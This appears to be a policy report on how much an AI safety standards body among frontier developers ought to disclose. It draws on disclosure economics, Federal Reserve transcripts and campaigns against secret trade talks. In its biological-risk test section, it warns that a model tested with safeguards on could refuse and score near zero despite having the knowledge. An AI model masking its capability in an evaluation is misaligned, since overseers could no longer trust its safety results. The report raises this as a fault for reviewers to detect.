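| Safe | Safe | 1/2 |

A verdict of "dangerous" is never worse for a reviewer's reputation than any other verdict and is sometimes better, so every reviewer is tempted to give it regardless of the evidence. The client knows this and learns nothing from the verdicts, which are right only half the time. If the client sees only whether the reviewer was right, reviewers best protect their reputations by being right as often as possible. They then follow their evidence and are right 62.5% of the time.

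The harm arises only when one verdict is much better for a reviewer's reputation than the other. When the difference is small, reviewers follow their evidence anyway, and the client benefits from seeing the verdicts too. Fear of a visible failure also keeps reviewers honest, so Prat concluded that a decision should stay secret until its effects can be seen. He noted that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gave citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials had carried it out.

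Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* qualifies the other half of Prat's result by showing that disclosing consequences can also do harm when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. If most models are safe, for example, a reviewer who wants a good record of correct verdicts may approve nearly all of them, and that record will look excellent until the reviewer approves a dangerous model.

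Prat's model is about experts who might ignore their own evidence, so it doesn't apply to everything a developer does. Prat contrasts it with an older result by Bengt Holmström, which shows that more information never hurts the client when the worry is that someone will avoid effort. Holmström's result fits the question of whether Google ran a test it promised to run, and publishing the answer should make Google more careful. Prat's warning applies better to a scientific panel that is still deciding what a test result means.

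### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Reserve tested these ideas by accident. Its rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts once they were five years old, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

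Hansen and colleagues compared the meetings in the four years before the discovery with those in the four years after it, using the 19 members serving at the time. They studied two parts of each meeting separately. In the discussion of the economy, members presented views they had spent weeks preparing. In the discussion of interest rates, Greenspan spoke first and the others had to respond, so they had more opportunity to follow his view.

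The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers. Using a computer model that sorts words into topics, they also measured how many topics each member covered, how closely a member's topics matched the committee's average and how likely the member was to disagree with Greenspan.

A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because the economy and the style of debate were also changing. The researchers therefore compared changes among members with different amounts of experience. Newcomers have more need to build a reputation than veterans do, so publication should affect them more. The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve system, as a percentage of the average for all members before the discovery.

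| Part of the meeting | Measure | Relative change among newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | Numbers quoted | +48% |
| The economy | Similarity to the committee's average topics | −1% to −7%, depending on the method |
| Interest rates | Numbers quoted | +78% |
| Interest rates | Statements made | −34% |
| Interest rates | Questions asked | −52% |
| Interest rates | Concentration on a few topics | +9% |
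| Interest rates | Estimated probability of not disagreeing with Greenspan | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared better, since they brought more data and raised subjects that others had not. But once Greenspan had stated his view, they asked fewer questions and kept to safer subjects. The evidence on disagreement is the weakest, because the effect was small and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a topic model with 70 topics instead of 40.

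To weigh the good effects against the bad, the researchers measured influence, meaning how far the topics a member raised came up again in what colleagues said later. After the discovery, newcomers had more influence on their colleagues, including Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved, and an influential member may still be wrong.

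The study is evidence against the claim that any record of a meeting destroys serious discussion, but it can't establish how companies would react. The committee's members were officials with a common public duty, while OpenAI and Google compete for customers. The officials also treated their formal meetings as the place to do the committee's business, whereas company executives could move a difficult conversation to a private call or leave SAFA. The change studied concerned word-for-word transcripts released after five years, so the study offers no evidence about live broadcasts and none against publishing a final agreement or an audit result.

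One option is to separate free discussion from formal statements. Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England, whose rate-setting committee debated freely on one day and read out prepared explanations of members' positions on the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the prepared statements after eight years, but not of the debate. SAFA could likewise keep its working meetings private and have each member put its reasons on the record when it votes.

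### A disclosure schedule

The schedule below applies this reasoning to a body such as SAFA, and most of it would suit the standards due to follow from the Accord. It has three audiences. The public gets whatever can be released without serious harm. Vetted reviewers are outside specialists with no financial tie to the developers who pass a security check and promise to protect dangerous details. The regulator is a public authority with the power to demand more. SAFA has no such supervisor yet, so its founders would have to name an agency willing to receive the material. The periods in the schedule are starting points for negotiation.

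| Item | Time of release | Audience | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the talks | When companies first meet to write a joint standard | Public | Nobody can comment on talks they don't know about |
| Participants | At the start, and after every change | Public | Shows conflicts of interest and who is missing |
| Funding | Before work begins, then every year | Public | Shows who could threaten to withdraw money |
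| Agenda | One week before each meeting, with security items in general terms | Public | Lets outsiders send evidence in time |
| Draft text | 60 days before adoption | Public; dangerous annexes to vetted reviewers and the regulator | Comments can still change the text |
| Final text | On the day of adoption | Public, with the same exception for annexes | Nobody can check compliance with an unknown rule |
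| Reasons | With the final text | Public | Shows which objections the drafters rejected, and why |
| Dissents | Votes and written dissents with the final text; any record of the debate after five years | Public | Reveals disagreement without exposing half-formed ideas |
| Test details | Method and threshold with the final text; questions before first use | Method and threshold to the public; questions to vetted reviewers and the regulator | Outsiders can judge the rule without learning dangerous methods |
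| Incident data | A warning at once; an account after the repair, or after 90 days with the method of attack left out | Warning to the regulator and affected developers; account to the public | Gives time for repairs but sets a limit to secrecy |
| Compliance results | Within 30 days of each audit | Result for each company and rule to the public; full report to the regulator | Rewards companies that keep the rules and exposes those that don't |

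The existence of the talks should be the easiest fact to get disclosed, because publicity does not seem to have ended the project. The companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, and they reportedly continued after the talks became public.

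The draft text will be harder to get. The companies can fairly object that publishing every version would encourage posturing, so it is better to ask for a single draft, released once they have provisionally agreed on it and without showing who proposed which clause. By then, they may have made too many bargains to reopen any of them, but requiring them to answer the main comments in writing would at least show whether they had considered them. The 60-day comment period matches the longer of FINRA's usual periods.

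The companies' best argument against publication concerns compliance results. SAFA would be voluntary, and a developer that expects bad publicity may refuse to join or may hide problems from its auditor. The nuclear institute reduces this risk by keeping its ratings confidential, but frontier developers have no public regulator whose published findings could substitute for confidential ratings. A reasonable compromise is to keep staff interviews and working papers confidential and to publish whether each company met each rule. A company could also have a short period to correct a minor failure before it is named.

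When the companies refuse to publish a document, outsiders can usefully ask what harm publication would cause, who may see the document instead, and when the secrecy will end. A company with a real security concern should be able to answer all three questions. If it says only that the talks are sensitive, it hasn't yet given a reason to withhold that particular document.

### A biological-risk test

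Suppose SAFA adopts a test of whether a model could help someone handle a dangerous virus. The test has 100 questions, and specialists score 50% on average. Members agree to withhold any model that scores 50% or more until they have adequate safeguards.

The test questions should stay secret because an attacker might learn something from them together with the answers. If the questions appeared online, developers might also train new models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores would no longer measure real ability.

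SAFA can, however, publish the threshold, because knowing that the limit is 50% doesn't help anyone grow a virus, and members have to know it anyway. It can also publish the general subject of the test, the number of questions, the specialists' average score, how it marks answers and what a developer must do after a bad result.

These facts let outsiders check how much a reported result shows. Say that a developer reports a score of 46% on a 100-question test and releases its model. If the questions are a fair sample of the subject, the standard error of the score is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100), or about 5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the model's true ability could lie between 36% and 56%. The developer has kept the rule as written, but the test can't show that the model is below the limit. With 1,000 questions, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, and 46%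 would be fairly reassuring. A journalist can work this out without seeing the questions, and can then ask why the rule has no safety margin.

The score itself needs more care, because a high score could show criminals which model to look for. A developer could report a result above the threshold to the regulator at once and publish the exact figure once its safeguards are in place. Until then, the public would know only that the developer had withheld a model.

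Outsiders cannot detect other faults without seeing the questions. If the questions are too hard, even a dangerous model will score below 50%. If they cover textbook facts, the test may miss the practical skill that an attacker lacks. A developer might also test the model with its safeguards on, so that it refuses to answer and scores close to zero despite having the knowledge. Vetted reviewers should check for all of these faults before members first use the test, and publish their conclusions without the questions. Someone other than the developers should choose the reviewers. The developers may ask the reviewers to remove a dangerous detail but not an unfavourable finding.

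## How campaigners fought secret trade talks

Between 1995 and 2016, governments negotiated four large economic agreements, mostly in secret. Each time, campaigners got hold of a draft, put it online and tried to change or stop the deal. None of the four agreements took effect in the form its negotiators had planned, though the campaigns contributed more to that outcome in some cases than in others.

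### The Multilateral Agreement on Investment

In May 1995 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based club of mostly rich countries, began negotiating the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI). The MAI would have required governments to treat foreign investors at least as well as domestic ones and to compensate them for expropriated property. Investors who thought a government had broken these rules could have taken it to international arbitration. The OECD's members planned to finish by May 1997.

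People disagreed about how secret the talks were. Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, denied that the governments had concealed anything, since they had announced the negotiations. He had run the OECD's economics department, and an organisation of New Zealand chief executives published his study. The US consumer group Public Citizen had found it "virtually impossible" to get information until someone leaked a draft. Both accounts can be true, because a government can announce a negotiation and still keep the text from outsiders.

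The draft came out early in 1997. rabble.ca credits the campaigners Tony Clarke, Martin Khor and Lori Wallach with obtaining a copy in March and spreading it by email and on websites. Public Citizen worked from a nearly complete 147-page text that it dated to February, while Multinational Monitor's *Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (1997) is a version distributed on 13 January. More than one version may have been circulating.

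Campaigners then explained the 147 pages of investment law in commentaries for specialists and primers for everyone else. Global Policy Forum contrasted these easily understood primers with an OECD report that mostly repeated statistics on growth and investment. The campaign eventually included more than 600 organisations in nearly 70 countries, according to a count by the political scientist Stephen Kobrin, quoted by rabble.ca. Toronto, San Francisco and Houston passed resolutions against the MAI, as globalautonomy.ca records, although no city had a vote on it.

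The negotiating governments could block the agreement by withholding their consent. If a large economy had walked out, the others would have had little reason to sign. In April 1998 ministers suspended the talks until October for what the OECD called a period of assessment and consultation. During the pause, the French government held an inquiry and asked Catherine Lalumière, a member of the European Parliament, to consult companies, unions, artists and campaign groups. She wrote the report with Jean-Pierre Landau, a senior finance official. Olsen (1998) circulated an English translation in *Global Civil Society*.

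Lalumière and Landau found that secrecy had left ministers uninformed too. Technical groups had done all the work and each year gave ministers the same generalities to approve. Nobody had asked the ministers whether investors should be able to take a state to arbitration, or whether every step towards opening a market should be irreversible. Lalumière and Landau concluded that amending the draft would not be enough and that governments should start again with a simpler agreement.

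In mid-October, two days after receiving the report, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin told the French parliament that France would not return to the talks (Assemblée nationale, *Question au Gouvernement n° 823*). He objected to the lack of real transparency and the loss of sovereignty to private interests, and complained that the United States had attached 400 pages of reservations. On 3 December 1998 the OECD announced that negotiations had ended, as a British minister confirmed in Hansard's *Multilateral Agreement for Investment*.

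### The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) contained shared rules against counterfeit goods and copyright infringement, including online. The European Union and its member states negotiated it with the United States, Japan and several other countries. Governments published little beyond summaries for the first two years.

WikiLeaks published a discussion paper on the planned agreement in May 2008, and drafts of individual chapters leaked later. Official requests achieved much less. In March 2009 the US trade office refused a records request from the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International on national-security grounds. The European Parliament had more leverage because the Lisbon Treaty had just given it a veto over trade agreements. In March 2010 it voted 633 to 13 to demand access to the texts, and the negotiators published an official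 draft the following month.

The largest protests began almost two years later, in January 2012, when the EU and 22 of its member states signed the agreement. They started in Poland and soon spread across Europe. People also emailed members of the European Parliament and phoned their offices. The Parliament received a petition with 2.8 million signatures, according to Benton's *European Parliament rejects ACTA*. Jasserand (2012), in *European Parliament*, gives the number as more than two million.

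The campaign had an unusually clear target in the European Parliament's vote on ACTA. Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012) explained that Parliament could approve or reject the agreement but not amend it, and that a rejection would keep out the EU and every member state. Because supporters could not save ACTA by softening a clause, they tried to delay the vote. EurActiv's *EU Parliament Rejects Anti-Piracy Treaty* reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had referred ACTA to the EU's highest court, and that the trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, urged members not to vote before the court gave its opinion.

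The Parliament went ahead with its vote without waiting for the court. Five of its committees had already opposed ACTA. The trade committee, which had the lead, voted 19 to 12 to reject it, finding the text too vague (The IPKat, 2012). On 4 July 2012 the full European Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. Many of those who abstained had wanted to wait for the court, but even if all 165 had voted in favour, ACTA would have had only 204 votes.

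Other signatories could still have gone ahead without the EU. ACTA needed six ratifications to enter into force, however, and only Japan ratified it.

### The Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement among 12 countries, including the United States and Japan. Negotiators kept the drafts confidential. Members of the US Congress could read the text in a guarded room, but they had to leave their notes behind and could not discuss the details in public. Industry representatives on official advisory committees also saw drafts.

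On 13 November 2013 WikiLeaks published the TPP's whole draft chapter on intellectual property, six days before the chief negotiators were due to meet in Salt Lake City. *Secret TPP Treaty IP Chapter* (2013) drew attention to the chapter's effects on medicines, publishers and internet services. The draft showed which countries supported which wording. WikiLeaks released other chapters over the next two years.

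Opponents in the United States concentrated on a different bill, which would grant trade promotion authority. Under this authority, often called "fast track", Congress must vote on a finished trade agreement by a deadline and cannot amend it. Without fast track, other governments would have hesitated to make their final concessions, because Congress could have reopened the deal. By the time of the leak, about 170 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives had signed letters opposing fast track, according to Scoop's *Secret TPP Text Leaked, "Corporate Power Grab" Criticized* (2013). In 2015 the main US labour federation paid for advertisements aimed at 16 senators and 36 House members, as Bloomberg reported.

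The opponents narrowly lost. The House passed the bill by 218 votes to 208, and President Obama signed it on 29 June 2015, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2015) records. But the law also contained new duties of disclosure. Bloomberg reported that the main one, publication before signature, was a response to complaints about the Pacific talks. The law requires the government to:

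- publish a detailed summary of its objectives at least 30 days before it starts talks with a country, and keep the summary up to date, under what is now a section of the US Code;
- let every member of Congress read the negotiating text, with access for some staff;
- publish the full agreement at least 60 days before the president signs it;
- appoint an officer to advise on transparency.

The US government published the TPP on 5 November 2015, 91 days before the 12 countries signed it on 4 February 2016. The negotiators had already settled the text in October, so outsiders could use that time to oppose the agreement but had little chance of changing a clause.

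Obama never put the TPP to a vote in Congress. Donald Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew the United States in January 2017, in his first week as president. The other 11 countries kept most of the text but suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property. The revised agreement came into force at the end of 2018.

### The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership

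The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in 2013. At first, the public could not see the instructions EU governments had given the Commission or either side's proposals. The EU became more open after a complaints body intervened.

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions and can criticise them and make recommendations, but cannot give them orders. In July 2014 Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, opened an inquiry into the talks on her own initiative. According to EU Reporter's *Ombudsman*, she acted because of concerns about undisclosed documents, delays and alleged privileged access for certain groups. Access Info Europe (2014) noted that she relied on court rulings on access to documents when she questioned the claim that disclosure would do harm.

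The inquiry ran for just over five months, and its steps are worth knowing for anyone planning a similar complaint:

1. On 29 July 2014 O'Reilly sent her first suggestions to the Commission's president in the European Ombudsman's *Letter to the European Commission requesting an opinion* (2014).
2. In September she asked the public for ideas. The investors' group Better Finance (2016) put the number of replies at more than 6,000.
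3. In October the EU's governments published the negotiating instructions.
4. In November the Commission announced a set of transparency measures, which the European Ombudsman (2015) described as ambitious.
5. On 6 January 2015 O'Reilly closed the inquiry with ten further suggestions. They covered earlier disclosure and the common negotiating texts, in which the two sides' proposals appear together. The Commission began publishing its own proposals the next day.
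6. In March she reported progress. The Commission had promised a complete list of its TTIP documents but was still trying to persuade the United States to be more open, according to Social Platform's *Ombudsman commends Commission for progress on transparency in TTIP negotiations*.

Campaigners were also building mass opposition. They asked the Commission to register an official European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must consider once a million people have signed. The Commission refused, so the campaigners ran the petition themselves and collected more than three million signatures by October 2015. An EU court later annulled the Commission's refusal.

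The American proposals stayed secret until Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of negotiating texts at the start of May 2016. Alemanno (2017) notes in *What the TTIP Leaks Mean for the On–going Negotiations and Future Agreement?* that this was the first leak to show the US position and that it covered 13 of the planned 24 chapters. Greenpeace estimated that it had published two-thirds of the latest text, according to The Independent. It also opened a public reading room in front of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, which is pictured in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will TTIP negotiations survive Greenpeace document dump?* (2016). There, any passer-by could read the kind of papers that legislators had read under guard.

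TTIP would have needed the consent of the European Parliament and the US Congress, and probably of national parliaments in Europe. None of them voted on it, because the negotiators never finished. Germany's economy minister said in August 2016 that the talks had in effect failed. The talks stopped after Trump's election, and in April 2019 the EU's governments formally declared their negotiating instructions obsolete.

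### The tactics as procedures

The campaigns used much the same methods, and each method has a right and a wrong way to do it.

The first job is to publish and annotate the text. Before publishing, campaigners should check that the document is genuine, for instance by comparing it with a second copy or with proposals already in public. They should post the whole text in sections that others can link to, with its date on every page and labels showing which words the parties have agreed and who proposed the rest. Negotiators usually put disputed wording in square brackets, so a reader who ignores the brackets may mistake one country's demand for a joint decision. Footnotes need the same care because they can also record disagreements. According to one footnote in the version of the MAI that Multinational Monitor posted, some delegations had concerns about counting permanent residents as investors.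 The footnote did not name those delegations, but campaigners could see that the definition was still in dispute and ask their own government which side it was on.

The next step is to translate each clause into a specific harm. A clause on "expropriation" means little to most people, but they understand a company demanding compensation because a city has changed its zoning rules. For each clause, it helps to write down who could do what to whom, which words would allow it, which exceptions might prevent it, and how the negotiators answer the objection. The table does this for four parts of the MAI. It draws on Lalumière and Landau's report, the objections collected in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Jackson, 1999), a report for the US Congress, and the replies of an OECD official in *Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Investment* (Geiger, 1998).

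| Part of the draft | Harm that critics named | Answer from the OECD side |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for expropriation | A company could claim compensation for a new zoning or environmental rule | General regulation would not normally count as expropriation |
| Arbitration between investors and states | Foreign companies would gain a route that citizens and local firms lack | Local firms can use national courts, which they know well |
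| Equal treatment of foreign investors | Cities could no longer favour companies with good labour or environmental records | The rule compares companies only in like circumstances, and countries can list exceptions |
| No return to old restrictions | A later government could not reverse a decision to open a market | Countries can list exceptions, and reviews of them cannot impose new duties without consent |

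Writing down the answers to the accusation is a good way to test it. The important word in the reply on expropriation is "normally", because it leaves open when a regulation would count as expropriation. A campaigner who asks about that word has a stronger case than one who claims that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) would have abolished environmental law.

Campaigners usually need expert readers to find questions of that kind, and should recruit them before publishing their claims. Lalumière and Landau were struck by how well the MAI's critics knew the subject and argued the law, which made their objections hard for the inquiry to dismiss as slogans. Experts can also tell campaigners how much of a leak is new. The day after WikiLeaks released the TPP chapter, the Center for Global Development's *Wikileaks’ Supporting Role in TPP Intellectual Property Fight* (2013) pointed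 to the many brackets in the text and explained that other countries had rejected the US proposals years earlier. Campaigners could therefore best use the leak to support those governments, rather than to announce that they had already given in.

Legislators can demand to read a draft when the public can't, but access to a guarded room does little for a legislator who has no specialist staff and cannot take notes away. German members of parliament got a reading room for TTIP in 2016 on similar terms, with no phones and no right to reveal what they had read. A legislator's aide should therefore ask for access for staff, permission to keep notes and permission to discuss the text with vetted outside experts. Campaigners should also keep asking for publication, because officials can otherwise point to the reading room as proof that the talks are open.

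A complaint to an ombudsman works best when it concerns specific acts. O'Reilly opened her inquiry over concerns that could each be checked, such as a withheld document, a late reply or a meeting granted to some groups but not others. The complaint should name the document, the date of the request, the reason the institution gave and the remedy sought. An ombudsman usually covers only public bodies, and the European one had no power over the US trade office.

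If an agreement goes to a vote, campaigners need to know who votes, when, by what majority, and whether the voters can amend the text or only accept or reject it. Campaigners against ACTA had to win several committee votes before the final one, and each negative opinion made the next easier to get. They also had to defeat a proposal for delay, which might have let the protests fade. Where no legislature has a vote, campaigners may instead target one government's decision to stay in the talks, as they did with the MAI.

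### Did leaked drafts mislead the public?

Negotiators often replied that campaigners had misread the leaks. Cecilia Malmström, the EU's trade commissioner, said that the Greenpeace papers reflected "each side's negotiating position, nothing else", as TerraDaily's *Greenpeace leaks US EU trade papers fears for consumers* reported. She said that if the EU and the United States were too far apart on an issue, they would not agree on it, and she called many of the headlines "a storm in a teacup". According to Statewatch (2016), Ignacio Garcia Bercero, the EU's chief negotiator, told journalists that the EU positions in the leak were already well known but accepted that the American ones might not be.

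She was right that a proposal is not an agreement, and a headline that treats it as one is false. But a proposal is still news because it shows what a government asked for in its citizens' name, and those citizens can no longer influence the agreement once it is final.

Malmström also said that the EU had defended the precautionary principle, which lets regulators restrict a product before its danger is certain. Greenpeace (2016) replied that the principle appeared in an EU position paper but not in the leaked joint texts. The Commission had published such papers after the Ombudsman's inquiry, so readers could compare the documents and see that Malmström and Greenpeace were describing different ones, although they could not learn from either what the final agreement would contain.

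ACTA's defenders had a better case on internet disconnection. Some leaked proposals had raised the possibility of cutting off people who repeatedly infringed copyright. The final text did not require this, yet some protesters in 2012 still warned of it. De Gucht complained that rumour had dominated the debate. Anyone could have checked the protesters' warning against the final text, which was public by then, but a leaked draft can keep circulating long after a new one has replaced it.

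The MAI's supporters made the charge most angrily. Rugman, in *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment*, accused a leading Canadian campaign group of "misinformation and half truths". Henderson, who was more measured, thought that campaigners had greatly overstated the agreement's importance, but also that governments and businesses had failed to argue for it. Geiger, who defended the MAI on nearly every point, admitted that the governments should have opened its main ideas to public debate early on. Because the talks were secret, campaigners were the first to explain the text to the public. By the time the OECD released a consolidated draft in April 1998, the talks were about to stop.

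### How much exposure achieved

The evidence is strongest for ACTA. By early 2012 the negotiators had resolved their differences, and the EU and most of its members had signed. No European Parliament election took place between the signature and the vote. The main change was the scale of public protest, which the Parliament called unprecedented. The leaks alone had much less effect. Almost four years passed between the first leak and the mass demonstrations, and an official draft was public for about half that time. The protesters had also just watched American internet users defeat an online piracy bill in Congress. Most likely, early exposure gave specialists time to work out their objections, and protest before a binding vote then led the Parliament to act on them.

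Campaigners were only partly responsible for ending the MAI. Mandle (2012), in *The Anti-Globalization Movement and the Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, records that the movement claimed a great victory, and Rugman, who regretted the result, also thought that campaigners had defeated the agreement. But the governments were in trouble before the campaign had much force. They missed their May 1997 deadline only weeks after the leak, partly because they disagreed among themselves, as Khor acknowledged in *A Commentary on the Draft Text of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment*. Jackson describes disputes over culture, preferences within the EU, and an American law that punished foreign companies for using property confiscated in Cuba. Business support, which might have rescued the agreement, was also weak. French companies told Lalumière and Landau that the MAI would be worth much more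 to them if emerging economies signed it.

The campaign still plausibly affected how the talks ended. Without it, the governments might have signed a weaker agreement full of exceptions, as they often do when they cannot settle a dispute. Henderson thought the two causes reinforced each other. Disagreement made the MAI less valuable to its supporters, while public opposition made it a risk for politicians who had barely noticed it before. The French inquiry fits this account, since the government ordered it after the protests and then cited both sovereignty and the American reservations as reasons to leave.

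The United States left the TPP as a result of the 2016 election, and the leaks were at most a small part of the reason. Trump objected to the agreement mainly because of American jobs, not secrecy or the chapter on intellectual property. Hillary Clinton, his Democratic opponent, came out against it in October 2015, a month before the official text was published. The other governments later suspended many of the provisions that campaigners had attacked, but several of those governments had opposed them from the start and no longer needed to satisfy the United States.

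The American election and disagreement between the two sides are enough to explain why TTIP failed. Even Malmström said in May 2016 that on some subjects the two sides were "simply not in agreement". Public opposition probably made European politicians less willing to compromise, especially in Germany, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the election and the disagreement.

A fifth agreement, the EU's trade deal with Canada, went ahead despite many of the same opponents. Listing only famous failed agreements would make campaigning look more powerful than it is. The three-million-signature petition was also against the Canada deal, and a German broadcaster leaked the text in 2014. The European Parliament could have blocked the deal but approved it in February 2017 by 408 votes to 254, and most of it took effect that September. Campaigners did win a concession when the EU and Canada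 replaced the old system of investor arbitration with a permanent tribunal whose members the two parties appoint.

The clearest gains were in procedure. After O'Reilly's inquiry, Europeans could read their own negotiators' proposals during the talks, which few had been able to do before. The American law of 2015 gives the public less, since it guarantees the full text only after negotiations end. But it applies to every agreement the government negotiates under it, including ones that nobody leaks.

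## Where AI standard-setting differs from trade policy

The disclosure duties that Congress adopted in 2015 apply when the US government negotiates a trade agreement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can write a shared standard without sharing a summary of their aims, letting anyone read the draft or allowing 60 days to study the final text. Many of the methods campaigners used on trade deals relied on rights against governments, and some of those methods don't work against companies.

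### Companies in place of governments

A records request is a legal demand that a public body release documents it holds. Most records laws don't cover companies, so nobody can use a request to get a SAFA draft that only the three sponsors have. An ombudsman can't investigate OpenAI for ignoring a letter. To get the draft, campaigners have to find a public body that holds a copy or a person willing to give them one.

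Even a public body may refuse to publish how it reviews AI models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these voluntary reviews by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose who took part. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials briefed a handful of firms and told them the framework would stay private. People in the industry worried that other firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Campaigners can use this concern to argue that secrecy could weaken the safety scheme.

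Trade agreements also usually face a veto point, such as a parliamentary vote, where someone outside the negotiation can stop or change the agreement. ACTA's opponents knew who would vote on it and what majority they needed. No parliament has to ratify SAFA's rules, and the Accord needed only signatures. Without a required vote, a legislature can't block an agreement by doing nothing. The United States never joined the TPP, and Congress didn't have to vote against it, but if Congress ignores SAFA, the companies can go ahead. Campaigners therefore have to work out whose consent the companies need before deciding where to send a petition.

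### A text that keeps changing

A signed treaty is hard to change because the other parties must agree and some may need a new vote at home, but developers can change a shared standard at their next meeting. The Accord gained deadlines and a promise of minimum standards little more than two months after its signing, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A leaked draft of those standards could be obsolete within weeks, whereas campaigners used the leaked MAI draft for more than a year.

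Quick revision can also help outsiders, because the companies could correct a badly worded rule without the renegotiation that a trade deal among 12 countries would require. A precise objection sent before a meeting may therefore achieve more than a long campaign afterwards. It is worth asking the companies to date every version and list what they changed.

Companies can leave an agreement as quickly as France left the MAI talks. France's exit gave the MAI's critics what they wanted. But if Anthropic left SAFA because membership had become embarrassing, it would no longer have to follow SAFA's rules, which is the opposite of what many of its critics want.

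An agreement among AI developers may also have no single text to leak. The Accord's commitments are already spread across the signed page, the December statement and any guidance each company writes for its staff. SAFA might also split its rules among several documents. A campaigner who annotates only one document may miss an exception in another. It is safer to group the documents by subject, such as testing before release, and to note which companies each one covers.

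Companies might even coordinate without a written rule. Project Glasswing is a coalition in which 40 large firms privately share technical data and "best practices". An article in ProMarket warned of a "transparency vacuum" in which these firms could align their behaviour in the market.

### Dangerous details

An early leak of a trade text can embarrass a negotiator or upset a bargain, but it rarely helps anyone build a weapon. A leaked SAFA document might, if it included biological test questions. By Anthropic's account, the threat is more than theoretical. The company said it had stopped several scientists' efforts to use its Claude model for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News.

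The advice to post a leaked trade text in full therefore doesn't apply to leaked AI safety standards. Campaigners need a specialist to check a leaked standard for dangerous passages before they publish it. They should mark every cut and explain in general terms what they removed, so that readers can tell a security precaution from selective editing. The companies may still call any publication reckless, and campaigners can best respond by pointing to the marked cuts.

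### Exposure to antitrust law

Governments can agree on tariffs because antitrust law doesn't bind states when they make treaties, but it does apply to companies that agree to hold back their products. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to make their products worse and to improve them more slowly. No court is known to have upheld the allegation.

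Trade campaigners had no comparable threat, nor anything like the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Such an exemption is a statute that shields specified cooperation among competitors from antitrust liability. Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Congress would have to vote on a statute, so this request partly restores the veto point that SAFA otherwise lacks.

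The sponsors don't agree that they need an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks and could do so without a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Companies that discuss only incident reports probably need an exemption less than companies that discuss when to release their models.

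Antitrust risk can also make scrutiny harder, because companies that fear a lawsuit have a reason to write down as little as possible or not to cooperate at all. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that the mere perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies from working together on safety. Campaigners who threaten to sue could therefore end the companies' talks altogether, which may not be the outcome they want.

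### Critics who want more and critics who want none

Most trade campaigners wanted to stop an agreement, but many critics of the AI talks want a stronger one that binds the companies. Public Citizen, which fought the MAI, signed a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. They asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set compulsory safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further than Congress. They called the developers' recent voluntary promises "a step forward", but said they go only as far as the companies allow.

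These critics could end up worse off if they defeat SAFA. When the MAI collapsed, governments kept the laws they already had, which was what many opponents were trying to protect. If SAFA collapses, the fallback in most places is each developer's own policy. A separate article on Lawfare describes the likely result, in which each developer may believe it is more careful than its rivals, conclude that it should keep going, and so help sustain a race they would all prefer to slow.

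A weak agreement can be worse than none if legislators take it as a reason not to pass a law. The Accord's text suggests the opposite effect, since its signatories accepted that later laws might contain the same steps. It isn't yet clear which effect is stronger, but outsiders can watch for evidence. Lehane said that OpenAI supports two bipartisan proposals for federal rules. If a sponsor later tells Congress that SAFA has made such rules unnecessary, the agreement is replacing regulation, and critics who want binding rules would have good reason to oppose it.

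Another group wants the coordination stopped because it sees safety rules as a way to protect the leading companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of trying to "form a cartel". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that, in his personal view, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He saw this as a request for barriers to entry.

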